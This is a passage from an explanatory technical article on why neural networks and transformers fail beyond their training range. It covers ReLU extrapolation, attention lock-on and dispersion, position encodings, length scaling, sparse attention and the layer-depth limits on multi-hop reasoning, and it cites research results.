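Each unit switches on or off at one value of $x$, which puts a bend in the graph, and the graph is straight between bends. A network that fits $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 needs its bends inside that interval. Past the last bend, the graph continues at the slope it had at $x = 1$, which is about 2. At $x = 3$ the network predicts about $1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 5$, where the true value is 9, and at $x = 10$ it predicts about 19 instead of 100.

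The same units, with the same weights, are active for inputs 1 and 3. If we identify a mechanism by its active components, both inputs use the same one, but the prediction is right for one input and off by 4 for the other.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this happens in every direction. For an idealised, infinitely wide network with two layers, and any direction $v$ away from the origin,

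$$f((t+h)v) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope. A theorem about infinity would matter little if the straight part began far away, but in ordinary networks it began almost at the edge of the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions beyond that edge had an $R^2$, the share of variation explained, above 0.99. The networks accordingly failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines.

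ReLU networks did extrapolate linear functions if the training data covered every direction from the origin. If one input had been constant in training, or always positive, they could get even a linear function wrong. The choice of unit also mattered. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well. A ReLU network and a squaring network can fit $x^2$ equally closely between 0 and 1, so you can't tell from tests in that interval which will be right at 3.

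### Attention that locks onto one token

Large activations can make an attention head attend almost entirely to one token. If the head's scores for three tokens grow tenfold, from 2, 1 and 0 to 20, 10 and 0, the first token's attention weight rises from 0.665 to 0.99995, and the head copies almost nothing from the other two.

In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) argue that this effect causes a failure of in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its input. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers to predict each value of $f$ in sequences $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$, where $f(x) = ax + b$. They drew $a$, $b$ and the inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model turns a number $x$ into a vector by multiplying a single learned vector by $x$, so the vector for 100 is a hundred times as long as the vector for 1.

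If the highest of $n$ attention scores exceeds every other by at least $\delta$, its weight satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\delta}}.$$

Naim and colleagues say that a gap of about 4 brings the weight close to 1. That is reasonable for 5 tokens, where the weight is at least 0.93. With 41 tokens, a gap of 4 guarantees a weight of only 0.58, and guaranteeing 0.99 takes a gap of about 8.3.

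In one test, the function was $f(x) = x$ and the inputs were 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. The model predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65. The first prediction had to be a guess because no example came before it. Two examples determine a straight line, but the last three predictions are still wrong. A larger test varied the standard deviation of the distribution for the first input only. The mean squared error was 0.000064 at the usual standard deviation of 1, 0.05 at 10 and 2.20 at 100.

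A second task, deciding whether every number in a sequence is positive, gives better evidence that attention causes the failure. When a sequence contained the number 70, nearly all the attention weight went to it, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive. The model made no errors on the sign of a single large number, so its failure was in combining the numbers. Networks made only of attention layers failed in the same way.

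Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax didn't help. Naim and colleagues propose replacing the exponential function with one that grows more slowly, which they call scaled signed averaging (SSA):

$$\alpha_i = \frac{g(s_i)}{\sum_j g(s_j)}, \qquad g(s) = (1 + b|s|)^{\,\mathrm{sgn}(s)\,p}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sgn}(s)$ is the sign of the score, and the model learns $b$ and $p$ in training. With $b = 1$ and $p = 2$, the two functions behave almost the same for small scores but very differently for large ones.

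| Scores | Softmax weights | SSA weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.643, 0.286, 0.071 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00000 | 0.783, 0.215, 0.002 |

SSA reduced the errors on both tasks. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 21.86 to 19.73 in a 114-million-parameter language model. But if one score keeps growing while the others stay fixed, SSA still concentrates on that score, though more slowly. The models also still performed poorly when the inputs and the functions both changed a lot.

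Language models are less prone to this failure because they receive numbers as tokens, and the vector for "100" doesn't have to be longer than the vector for "1". After further training on the positivity task, Llama 3.1 8B handled large numbers but not sequences longer than those it had trained on.

### What layer normalisation can and can't do

Layer normalisation discards a vector's overall size, which limits how far a large input can push the output. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output within fixed bounds, however far the input lies from the training data. Without that step, the output can grow without limit. In their experiments with small networks, outputs continued in a straight line without normalisation and soon levelled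 off with it.

Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction need not be correct. For $x^2$, a prediction that levels off is worse than a straight line. Levelling off did help the researchers predict a structural property of proteins larger than those in training, where $R^2$ was 0.50 with normalisation and 0.31 without.

Normalisation doesn't stop attention from locking on. GPT-2's standard design applies it before every attention layer, and models of that type still locked on. This suggests that the length of the vector for 100 isn't the whole explanation. A very large number may also outweigh everything else in its vector, which changes the vector's direction as well as its length. Normalised vectors can still produce large gaps between attention scores. Two of them with 256 entries that point the same way have a score of $256/\sqrt{256} = 16$, and two at right angles have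 a score of 0. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) shows that as the number of entries in such vectors grows, a softmax layer that takes them as input tends to put all its weight on one item.

Normalisation can also erase information that a network needs. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained one-layer networks to count the cells of each colour in grids of up to 6 by 6. A version with neither softmax nor layer normalisation was still perfect on 100 by 100 grids. When the researchers put normalisation back into the attention block, accuracy was 99.97% on 6 by 6 grids but fell to 46% on 12 by 12 grids.

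Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, worked out why the count suffers. Normalisation after attention turns the count $n$ into an angle on an arc, and the steps between neighbouring angles shrink as $n$ grows. In their construction, the network's estimate is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{1 + \omega^2 n^2}},$$

where $\omega$ depends on the weights. With $\omega = 0.001$, the estimate is 99.5 for a true count of 100 and 707 for a true count of 1,000. It never passes 1,000, much like the leaky LSTM. Other weights extend the range, and normalisation with a learned scale even needs smaller weights than softmax attention alone to count up to a given large number. But for any fixed weights there is a count beyond which the estimate is wrong.

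Activations can also leave their range by shrinking. On longer inputs, attention weight spreads over more tokens (dispersion), so attention outputs vary less from one input to another. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found this in Llama-3.2-1B. They also trained one-layer networks to pick the largest of up to 16 items. With 1,024 items, normalising the attention output raised accuracy only from 78% to 81%. Normalisation restored the overall spread of the vector's entries, but each entry still varied too little from input to input.

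### Positions beyond the trained length

In a language model, long inputs also bring unfamiliar positions. Most open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The contribution of one pair to the attention score then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

$$r \cos(\theta\,(i - j) + \varphi),$$

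with $r$ and $\varphi$ set by the contents of the query and key, and $\theta$ a fixed speed that differs from pair to pair. Fast pairs complete many turns during training, so a greater distance brings them back to familiar angles. Slow pairs don't complete even one. A pair that turns once in 50,000 tokens covers 59 degrees within 8,192 tokens and 118 degrees within 16,384. In training, the cosine of that angle stays between 1 and 0.52, and on the longer input it falls to −0.47. *Beyond Real* (2025) identifies such unseen negative values as a reason for failure beyond the trained length. Normalising the vectors can't help, since a rotation leaves their length as it was.

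Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, measured the effect in a 345-million-parameter transformer trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the model found a single fact in a long text 100% of the time, and 99% of the time when similar facts surrounded it. At twice the length, it scored 0% on both tasks. The researchers then used a method called YaRN to slow the rotations and bring the angles back towards the trained range, without changing any weights. The scores at twice the length rose to 99% and 93%. YaRN also adjusts how sharply attention focuses, so the change in angles may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the ability to retrieve facts was evidently intact in the weights. On a harder task, tracing a value through a chain of variables, the model scored 42% at the trained length and 21% at twice that length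 with YaRN.

Older models learn a separate vector for each position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that in small networks of this kind, the vectors for positions beyond the trained length stay at their random starting values, or shrink to zero if training penalises large weights. Accuracy at those positions is close to chance.

Leaving out position encodings doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn to infer positions without them. Hu and colleagues trained a model without position encodings, using an attention design called HiLS that selects relevant chunks of the text. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, token positions became easier to read from the model's internal values. Average accuracy at the trained length rose from 82.3% to 88.7%, but at sixteen times that length it fell from 42% to 1%, a decline that testing only at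 the trained length would have missed.

Another option is to keep the fast rotations and drop the slow ones, which avoids the unfamiliar angles. With this encoding, a HiLS model found a single fact 99% of the time at 64 times the trained length. An ordinary transformer with the same encoding did so 99% of the time at twice the trained length, 75% at four times and 0% at sixteen times, so unfamiliar angles can't be the only cause of failure on long inputs. *Jet-Long* (2026) names the spreading of attention over irrelevant tokens as a separate cause.

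## Why does attention lose focus as the input grows longer?

An attention head can fail on a long input even if every score stays within the range it had in training. Softmax turns a token's score into a weight by dividing by a sum over all the tokens the head attends to. Dispersion occurs because every extra token makes that sum larger, so a relevant token loses weight as the input grows, even if its own score stays the same.

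### Why no token can keep its weight

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2025) proves that dispersion is unavoidable if the scores are bounded and the *temperature* is fixed. Softmax divides every score by the temperature $\theta$ before exponentiating it. The usual formula has $\theta = 1$, and lower temperatures concentrate the weight on the highest scores.

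Suppose the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $n$ tokens all lie between $m$ and $M$, and call $\delta = M - m$ their spread. The weight of token $j$ is $\alpha_j = e^{s_j/\theta} / \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k/\theta}$.

The numerator lies between $e^{m/\theta}$ and $e^{M/\theta}$. The denominator has $n$ terms in that same range, so it lies between $n e^{m/\theta}$ and $n e^{M/\theta}$. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest by the smallest, gives

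$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\, e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

With $\delta$ and $\theta$ fixed, both limits shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Doubling the length of the input halves the most attention any token can receive.

The attention scores in a transformer are bounded because its vocabulary is finite. There are only finitely many starting vectors, so their lengths have a maximum. A feed-forward layer is a continuous function, so it can't turn vectors from a closed, bounded region into arbitrarily long ones. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which can't be longer than the longest of them, however many there are. After any fixed number of layers, the vectors therefore still lie in a region whose size depends on the weights but not on the length of the input. The queries and keys are bounded in the same way, so the scores computed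 from them are too. Rotary position embedding doesn't change the lengths of vectors, so the limit on the scores stays the same.

Therefore, in any given transformer, each head that attends to the whole input must disperse once the input is long enough. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how attention could stay focused if scores had no lower limit. If the $j$-th token has the score $\ln(1/j^2)$, the first token keeps at least $6/\pi^2$ of the weight, or about 61%, no matter how many tokens follow.

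Dispersion eventually causes errors. For example, a network might have to identify the largest item in a set that contains one large item and many copies of a smaller one. As more copies are added, the weight of the large item approaches zero, and the head's output approaches what it would be if all the items were small. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two outputs become identical, and the network must be wrong about one of the two sets.

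### How long is long enough?

For a given score spread $\delta$, a token's weight is highest when every other token scores exactly $\delta$ below it. At the usual temperature, this weight equals the earlier lower bound, $1/(1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\delta})$.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B, a small open model, on a file of computer code about 4,000 tokens long. The spread averaged 5.69 across the attention heads. The table shows the highest weight possible with that spread, and the spread a head would need to keep a weight of 0.9.

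| Tokens | Highest weight at a spread of 5.69 | Spread needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 4.9 |
| 297 | 0.50 | 7.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 10.5 |
| 16,384 | 0.02 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 16.0 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for $\delta$, which gives $\delta = \ln(9(n-1))$. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the spread the head needs. An actual head usually does worse than the middle column shows, because some of the other tokens score close to the top one.

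Tran and colleagues proved that attention still disperses if the exponential is replaced with any other continuous, positive function, as long as the head still divides by the sum. This includes the function that Naim and colleagues designed to stop attention from locking onto one token. Their function grows more slowly than the exponential, so it gives a relevant token less of an advantage over the others. With $b = 1$ and $p = 2$, a token that scores 5.69 while all others score 0 falls to half the total weight at about 46 tokens, compared with 297 for softmax.

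### Picking the largest of 16,384 items

To see dispersion in a trained network, Veličković and colleagues built one with a single attention head. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels. The network had to output the label of the item with the highest priority. On sets of 16, its head put nearly all the attention weight on the right item.

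The researchers then tested the network on larger sets without changing its weights. They also tried an *adaptive temperature*, which means lowering the temperature based on how evenly the head has spread its attention. The results are averages over ten training runs, and guessing would give 10%.

| Items | Accuracy | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
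| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The same head with the same weights fails on longer inputs, even though the items' priorities and labels come from the same distributions as before. Whether it still uses the same mechanism depends on how the mechanism is described. "Copy the label of the highest-priority item" describes the head well at 16 items and badly at 16,384. "Take a softmax-weighted average of the labels" is correct at every size, but isn't enough on its own to predict whether the answer will be right. Researchers who examine heads on short inputs tend to give descriptions of the first kind. Veličković and colleagues point out that the heads in published circuits always look sharp on inputs like those in training.

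Besides causing dispersion, larger sets make the top items harder to tell apart because their priorities are closer together. The two highest priorities differ by 1/17 on average in a set of 16, and by 1/16,385 in a set of 16,384. The head sometimes gives the wrong item the highest score, so setting the temperature to zero would make accuracy worse by putting all the weight on that item. These errors probably also explain why adaptive temperature helps so little, since sharper attention doesn't help when it falls on the wrong item.

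The correction is harder to apply in a full language model. It didn't work well for Gemma 2B on a benchmark of thirty classical algorithms when used only at test time. Numbers in this benchmark often take up several tokens, so a head shouldn't focus on just one of them. Using the correction during fine-tuning as well improved results on nearly all thirty algorithms.

### Scaling the scores with length

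If the necessary spread grows with the logarithm of $n$, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by $\log n$. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at this by experiment. He trained a language model that could learn a separate multiplier for every input length up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned multipliers followed a logarithmic curve. *Scalable-Softmax* builds the curve in:

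$$\alpha_j = \frac{n^{c s_j}}{\sum_k n^{c s_k}} = \frac{e^{(c \log n)\, s_j}}{\sum_k e^{(c \log n)\, s_k}},$$

where each head learns its own constant $c$. The lemma no longer applies, because the temperature is now $1/(c \log n)$ and falls as the input grows. If the top score leads the second by more than $1/c$, its weight approaches 1. If all the scores lie within $1/c$ of each other, every weight still approaches 0.

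If one token scores 5 above all the others, its weight under softmax falls from 0.91 at 16 tokens to 0.009 at 16,384. Under Scalable-Softmax with $c = 0.43$, its weight rises from 0.96 to 0.99999 over the same range.

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then hid a sentence containing a seven-digit number in longer texts and asked the models for the number. The model with Scalable-Softmax retrieved it fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, where the ordinary model failed. This comparison probably overstates the effect of dispersion, because Nakanishi also slowed the position rotations in both models without retraining them, and that change alone made the ordinary model worse even on short texts.

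Replacing softmax with Scalable-Softmax after training helped much less than using Scalable-Softmax from the start. A variant with an extra learned constant in the multiplier had the lowest training error but was clearly worse at retrieving numbers from long texts. A developer who compared the variants only at the trained length would therefore have chosen one that performs worse on long texts.

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence that dispersion causes failures. They changed only the sharpness of attention in an already trained model, their ordinary transformer without slow position rotations. As the input grew from the trained length of 8,192 tokens to 65,536, the average entropy of the model's attention rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread, and these values correspond to equal attention to about 85 and 1,180 tokens.

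The researchers multiplied each query beyond position 8,192 by a factor that grows with the logarithm of its position. At position 65,536 the factor is only 1.21, close to the 1.23 by which $\log n$ itself grows over that range. This roughly halved the rise in entropy and had a large effect on retrieval:

| Task and length | Unmodified | Scaled queries |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, 65,536 tokens | 1% | 100% |
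| One fact, 131,072 tokens | 0% | 98% |
| A fact among similar ones, 32,768 tokens | 4% | 97% |
| A fact among similar ones, 131,072 tokens | 0% | 48% |

So the weights that find a fact in a short text could also find it in a text sixteen times as long, once attention was slightly sharper. But when the task was to trace a value through a chain of variables, the model scored only about 20% with scaling at 32,768 and 65,536 tokens, compared with 54% at the trained length.

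In theory, both too little and too much scaling do harm. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found that $\log n$ is the critical rate in a simplified model of attention. In that model, too little scaling makes all the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction, and too much stops the tokens from exchanging any information. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right rate depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest, which explains why earlier analyses found rates from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$.

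Multiplying scores by $\log n$ works when the relevant token leads by a fixed margin, as may happen with a distinctive fact in a long text. In the maximum-retrieval task, the top item's lead over the runner-up shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, far faster than $\log n$ grows. A head whose scores vary smoothly with priority would therefore still spread its attention over many items with near-maximum priority.

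### When there are more documents to confuse

Both difficulties appear together in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, a study by Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) of models that search a collection of documents placed in their input. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on collections of 256 documents to take a question and produce the code of the document that answered it. The model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000, which is about a million tokens.

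The researchers split one middle layer's output into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from all the others. The right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The whole output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a vector of roughly the usual size that came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

Scalable-Softmax raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%. Accuracy rose to 18.8% when the later layers could attend only to the 256 documents that scored highest in an earlier layer. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator lets a head give some of its weight to no token, but it doesn't counter the growing sum. This change raised accuracy only to 2.5%.

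Much of the loss that remains after the repair, at 17% or 19% accuracy, comes from the task getting harder, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested a conventional search model, which compares the question with each document separately and so has no attention to spread across documents. Its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range. Dispersion therefore accounts for roughly the difference between 0.2% and 20%, and the harder task for most of the fall from 96% to 20%. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on this test, which is about what the harder task alone would produce.

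### Attending to fewer tokens

The theorem applies to heads that attend to the whole input, so it doesn't apply to a head if the number of tokens it attends to stops growing. In *local* or sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of its neighbours. This fixes the number of terms in the denominator, but the head can't attend to anything outside the window. *INTRA* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B with a window of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers. Its retrieval score was 1.000 on texts of about 4,000 tokens and 0.111 on texts of about 32,000 tokens, where the window covers an eighth of the text. The sparse design that retrieved best in the comparison let four layers attend across the whole text.

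According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), a model with a sliding window that also keeps the first few tokens can continue to write coherent text but can't retrieve anything that has left the window. Someone who judged the model by its fluency would miss this failure.

*Sparse* attention selects the tokens that seem relevant, wherever they are in the text. A common version divides the text into blocks, scores each block, and attends only to a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. This keeps attention focused, but the model then depends on selecting the right blocks from a number that grows with the text. Hu and colleagues compared two such designs, Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and HiLS, which they had found to work at 64 times the trained length. Both used the same position encoding, and entropy hardly changed in either between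 8,192 and 65,536 tokens. Yet NSA's accuracy at finding one fact fell from 89% at the trained length to 25% at four times that length, while HiLS stayed at 100%.

HiLS and NSA differed in how they ranked blocks. At 65,536 tokens, HiLS ranked a block containing the fact first in at least one layer 98% of the time, compared with 10% for NSA. NSA's attention was still concentrated, but mostly on the wrong blocks, so a monitor that measured only how concentrated attention was would have shown little difference between the two.

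*MSA*, another sparse design, held up well in one test but poorly in another. *MSA* (2026) reports that its score for answering questions, as judged by a language model, fell only from 4.023 to 3.669 as the text grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. The ordinary model it was built on dropped below 1.5 by 512,000. When Gollapudi and colleagues asked the four-billion-parameter version to name the right document, its accuracy fell from 93.8% among 500 documents to 16.0% among 10,000. Their collections were full of documents chosen to resemble the right one, which made selection much harder than in the first test.

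The theorem also doesn't apply to *unnormalised* attention, which doesn't divide by the sum, so additional tokens leave the weights of existing ones unchanged. Veličković and colleagues give linear and sigmoid attention as examples, though the versions of linear attention that Tran and colleagues analysed do divide by a sum, and those disperse. Without the division, a head has more difficulty ranking tokens against each other. Irrelevant tokens can also still outweigh the relevant one. If the relevant token has a weight of 1 and 10,000 irrelevant tokens have a weight of 0.001 each, the irrelevant tokens have a combined weight of 10 and may dominate the output unless their values cancel.

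Two other ways to keep attention focused make models hard to train. A head with zero temperature attends to a single token, but training large transformers with such heads tends not to work well. With discontinuous feed-forward layers, the argument that attention scores are bounded would no longer hold, but the usual training methods rely on small changes in the weights having small effects.

### Models that read a million tokens

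One objection is that the theorem concerns a limit, and current models seem to cope with very long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, reports results on a test that hides eight similar passages in a long text. Astra scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the long-standing problems of long inputs.

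The theorem is compatible with these results. It guarantees that every head eventually loses focus, but the length at which this happens grows exponentially with the spread. The average spread in Gemma 2B was 5.69, but the largest was 14.78. A head with that spread could give half its weight to one token among 2.6 million others. In the larger Gemma 7B, the largest spread was 32.74, enough to do the same among more than 100 trillion tokens. The proof that errors must occur also matters little in practice, because for a head with a spread of 5.69, in 32-bit arithmetic, it guarantees an error only at about 2.5 billion items. Veličković and colleagues' small network was already failing at a few hundred items.

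The theorem implies that an attention head works reliably only up to a certain input length, just as it works reliably only within a certain range of activation sizes. A head can still handle long inputs, but its limit depends on the spread of scores it learned and on how close other tokens' scores are to that of the token it should focus on, and a test on short inputs reveals neither.

Developers have also moved away from the design the theorem describes. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites MiniMax M3, an open model from June 2026 that uses sparse attention for inputs of a million tokens, and Nemotron-H, which combines transformer layers with recurrent Mamba layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* covers such hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues say that Qwen models scale their attention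 scores with input length. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe Astra's attention, so we can't tell from Astra's test scores whether ordinary softmax attention works well at that length. According to the announcement, OpenAI's coding tool lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, which reduces how much the model has to attend to at once.

Many models still lose accuracy well within their advertised limits. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that several lost more than 40% of their score on retrieval and question answering as the input grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. Models trained to reason step by step held up better, and 11 of 15 lost less than a quarter of their overall score. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that 11 models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

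In that second study, accuracy fell fastest on questions that require combining information from many places. Dispersion alone wouldn't predict this, because the theorem is about tasks whose answer depends on a few tokens, and an average over many tokens suffers less when attention spreads. Combining information does require a model to ignore irrelevant text, but it also takes more steps than finding a single fact.

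The number of steps also matters in Anthropic's tests. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports results from the company's system card for GraphWalks, a benchmark that presents a network of links as a long list. On inputs of up to a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding every point that links directly to a given one. When it had to follow links outwards from a starting point, one after another, it scored 91.1 on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on inputs of up to a million.

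## Why does layer-by-layer reasoning fail on longer chains?

Following a chain of links is hard for a transformer even when the input is short, because each step needs the previous step's result. Within a forward pass, only later layers can use that result, and the number of layers is fixed. A mechanism that uses at least one layer per step can therefore run out of layers on a long chain, even though every part of it still works as it did on shorter ones.

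Researchers study this with *multi-hop* questions, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" If Jennifer's teacher is William and William's instructor is Frank, the answer is Frank. Each fact is a hop. The reasoning is *implicit* if the model has to answer without first writing William's name.

### One person after another

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models with GPT-2's 12-layer design on facts about invented people. The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations, such as teacher, instructor and advisor. The training text contained every fact and a sample of multi-hop questions with answers. They then tested the models on other questions about the same facts.

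With enough training questions, the models correctly answered every test question with two, three or four hops. To find out how, the researchers trained probes to identify each person in the chain from the internal values of a four-hop model. The probes could identify all four people at the last token before the answer, but not at other positions.

Activation patching then showed that the model looked up one person after another across its layers. The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, between questions whose chains differed in one person. When the first person differed, patching had the largest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. The second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth in later layers.

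If each hop takes about one layer, shallow networks should fail on long chains. Yao and colleagues checked this on their smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A chain of $k$ hops took roughly $k+1$ layers. A 12-layer model succeeded with the same training data, so the low scores probably come from having too few layers.

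Longer chains also took far more training data. On the larger dataset, 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took 10 times as many and four hops 100 times as many. With 50 times as many, accuracy on four hops was still only 6.3%, where guessing would give 1%. This is probably because each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20, the number of relations. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Teaching easier questions first reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 100 times the original 20,000 to 5 times, not counting the 132,000 easier questions.

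A model can also fail on a longer chain when it has enough layers, because it never learned to use the extra ones for another lookup. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to give a birth year that they could find only by first identifying another person. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, got about half the questions right, and most models were close to guessing. All the models were nearly perfect on the one-hop version. Transformers with 8 billion parameters usually have about 30 layers, so a lack of layers can't explain why they struggle with two hops.

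### What the depth bound proves

Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer, and vectors with $d$ entries of $p$ bits each,

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

The proof splits the computation between two people: Alice, who has the relations in the question, and Bob, who has only the name at the end. Each position attends only to earlier ones, so Alice can compute everything before the name by herself. Bob handles the last four tokens, which are the name, the question mark, "Answer" and a colon. The only information he needs from Alice is what the attention heads copy from her part of the question.

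The theorem assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the name, so Alice can compute each head's weighted average in advance and send only the result. She sends one $pd$-bit vector for each of $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers at four tokens, for a total of $4LpdH$ bits.

Bob must be able to get the right answer from this message for any name. The message therefore has to determine the whole chain of relations as a function from people to people, and $4LpdH$ bits can distinguish at most $2^{4LpdH}$ functions. It remains to find relations that produce many different functions. Imagine people at a round table. One relation moves everybody along by one seat, and the other sends whoever is in a particular seat out of the room for good. Who ends up outside depends on the order in which the two relations occur. Chains of length $k$ give at least $(3/2)^k$ different functions if there are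 at least $k+2$ people, so

$$4LpdH \ge k \log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} > \tfrac{k}{2},$$

and rearranging gives the bound.

For GPT-2's design, with $d = 768$, $H = 12$ and 16 bits per entry, $8pdH$ is 1,179,648. The bound therefore forces a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.18 million hops, which would also require more than a million people. The proof counts 768 entries per head, but each head in GPT-2 outputs only 64, which lowers the figure to about 98,000 hops. The theorem establishes that there is a limit, but it can't explain a failure at five hops. The better explanation is that the networks learned a method that uses about one layer per hop, whether or not a transformer needs that many.

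The proof of the bound also assumes that attention doesn't depend on the name. Yao and colleagues couldn't prove the bound without this assumption, but they consider it reasonable because they see no obvious way that name-dependent attention would help. For relations that only rearrange people, a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that no fixed number of layers is enough for chains of every length, though it doesn't establish how fast the number must grow.

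### Doubling the jump

A transformer needs far fewer layers to follow a long chain if it can work on all parts of the chain at once. Suppose the prompt lists who teaches whom, and the question is who is eight steps up from Jennifer. Going one step at a time takes eight lookups in a row. The network can instead look up everyone's teacher at the same time, each at that person's own position in the text. In the next layer, each position copies the result from the teacher's position, so it now holds the teacher's teacher. One more layer reaches four steps up the chain, and another reaches eight.

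This method, called *pointer doubling*, takes about $\log_2 k$ layers for $k$ hops. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for a task of this kind, with one attention head per layer. That is 4 layers for 5 hops and 11 layers for 1,000. The paper also gives evidence that narrow transformers can't do much better, assuming a conjecture about parallel computation. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves a similar result for an approximate form of attention that needs less computation. Its proof uses the binary digits of $k$ to split the hops into jumps, so 13 hops become jumps of 8, 4 and 1.

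The order of the facts in the prompt affects how far a network can get. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, analysed networks in which each position holds a stretch of the chain and can join it to other stretches that share a member. If the facts appear in order, a position can extend its stretch at only one end, since it can't attend to later text, and the stretch doubles in length with each layer. In the most favourable order it can grow at both ends and triple. With $L$ attention layers and wide enough vectors, the maximum number of steps is therefore between

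$$2^{L-1} - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}.$$

| Attention layers | One step per layer | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| 12 | 11 | 2,047 | 88,573 |

Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer network that reached the predicted maximum. A 12-layer network that goes step by step and one that doubles could give the same answers on every chain of up to 11 steps and different answers on longer chains, so a test on only the shorter chains wouldn't tell them apart.

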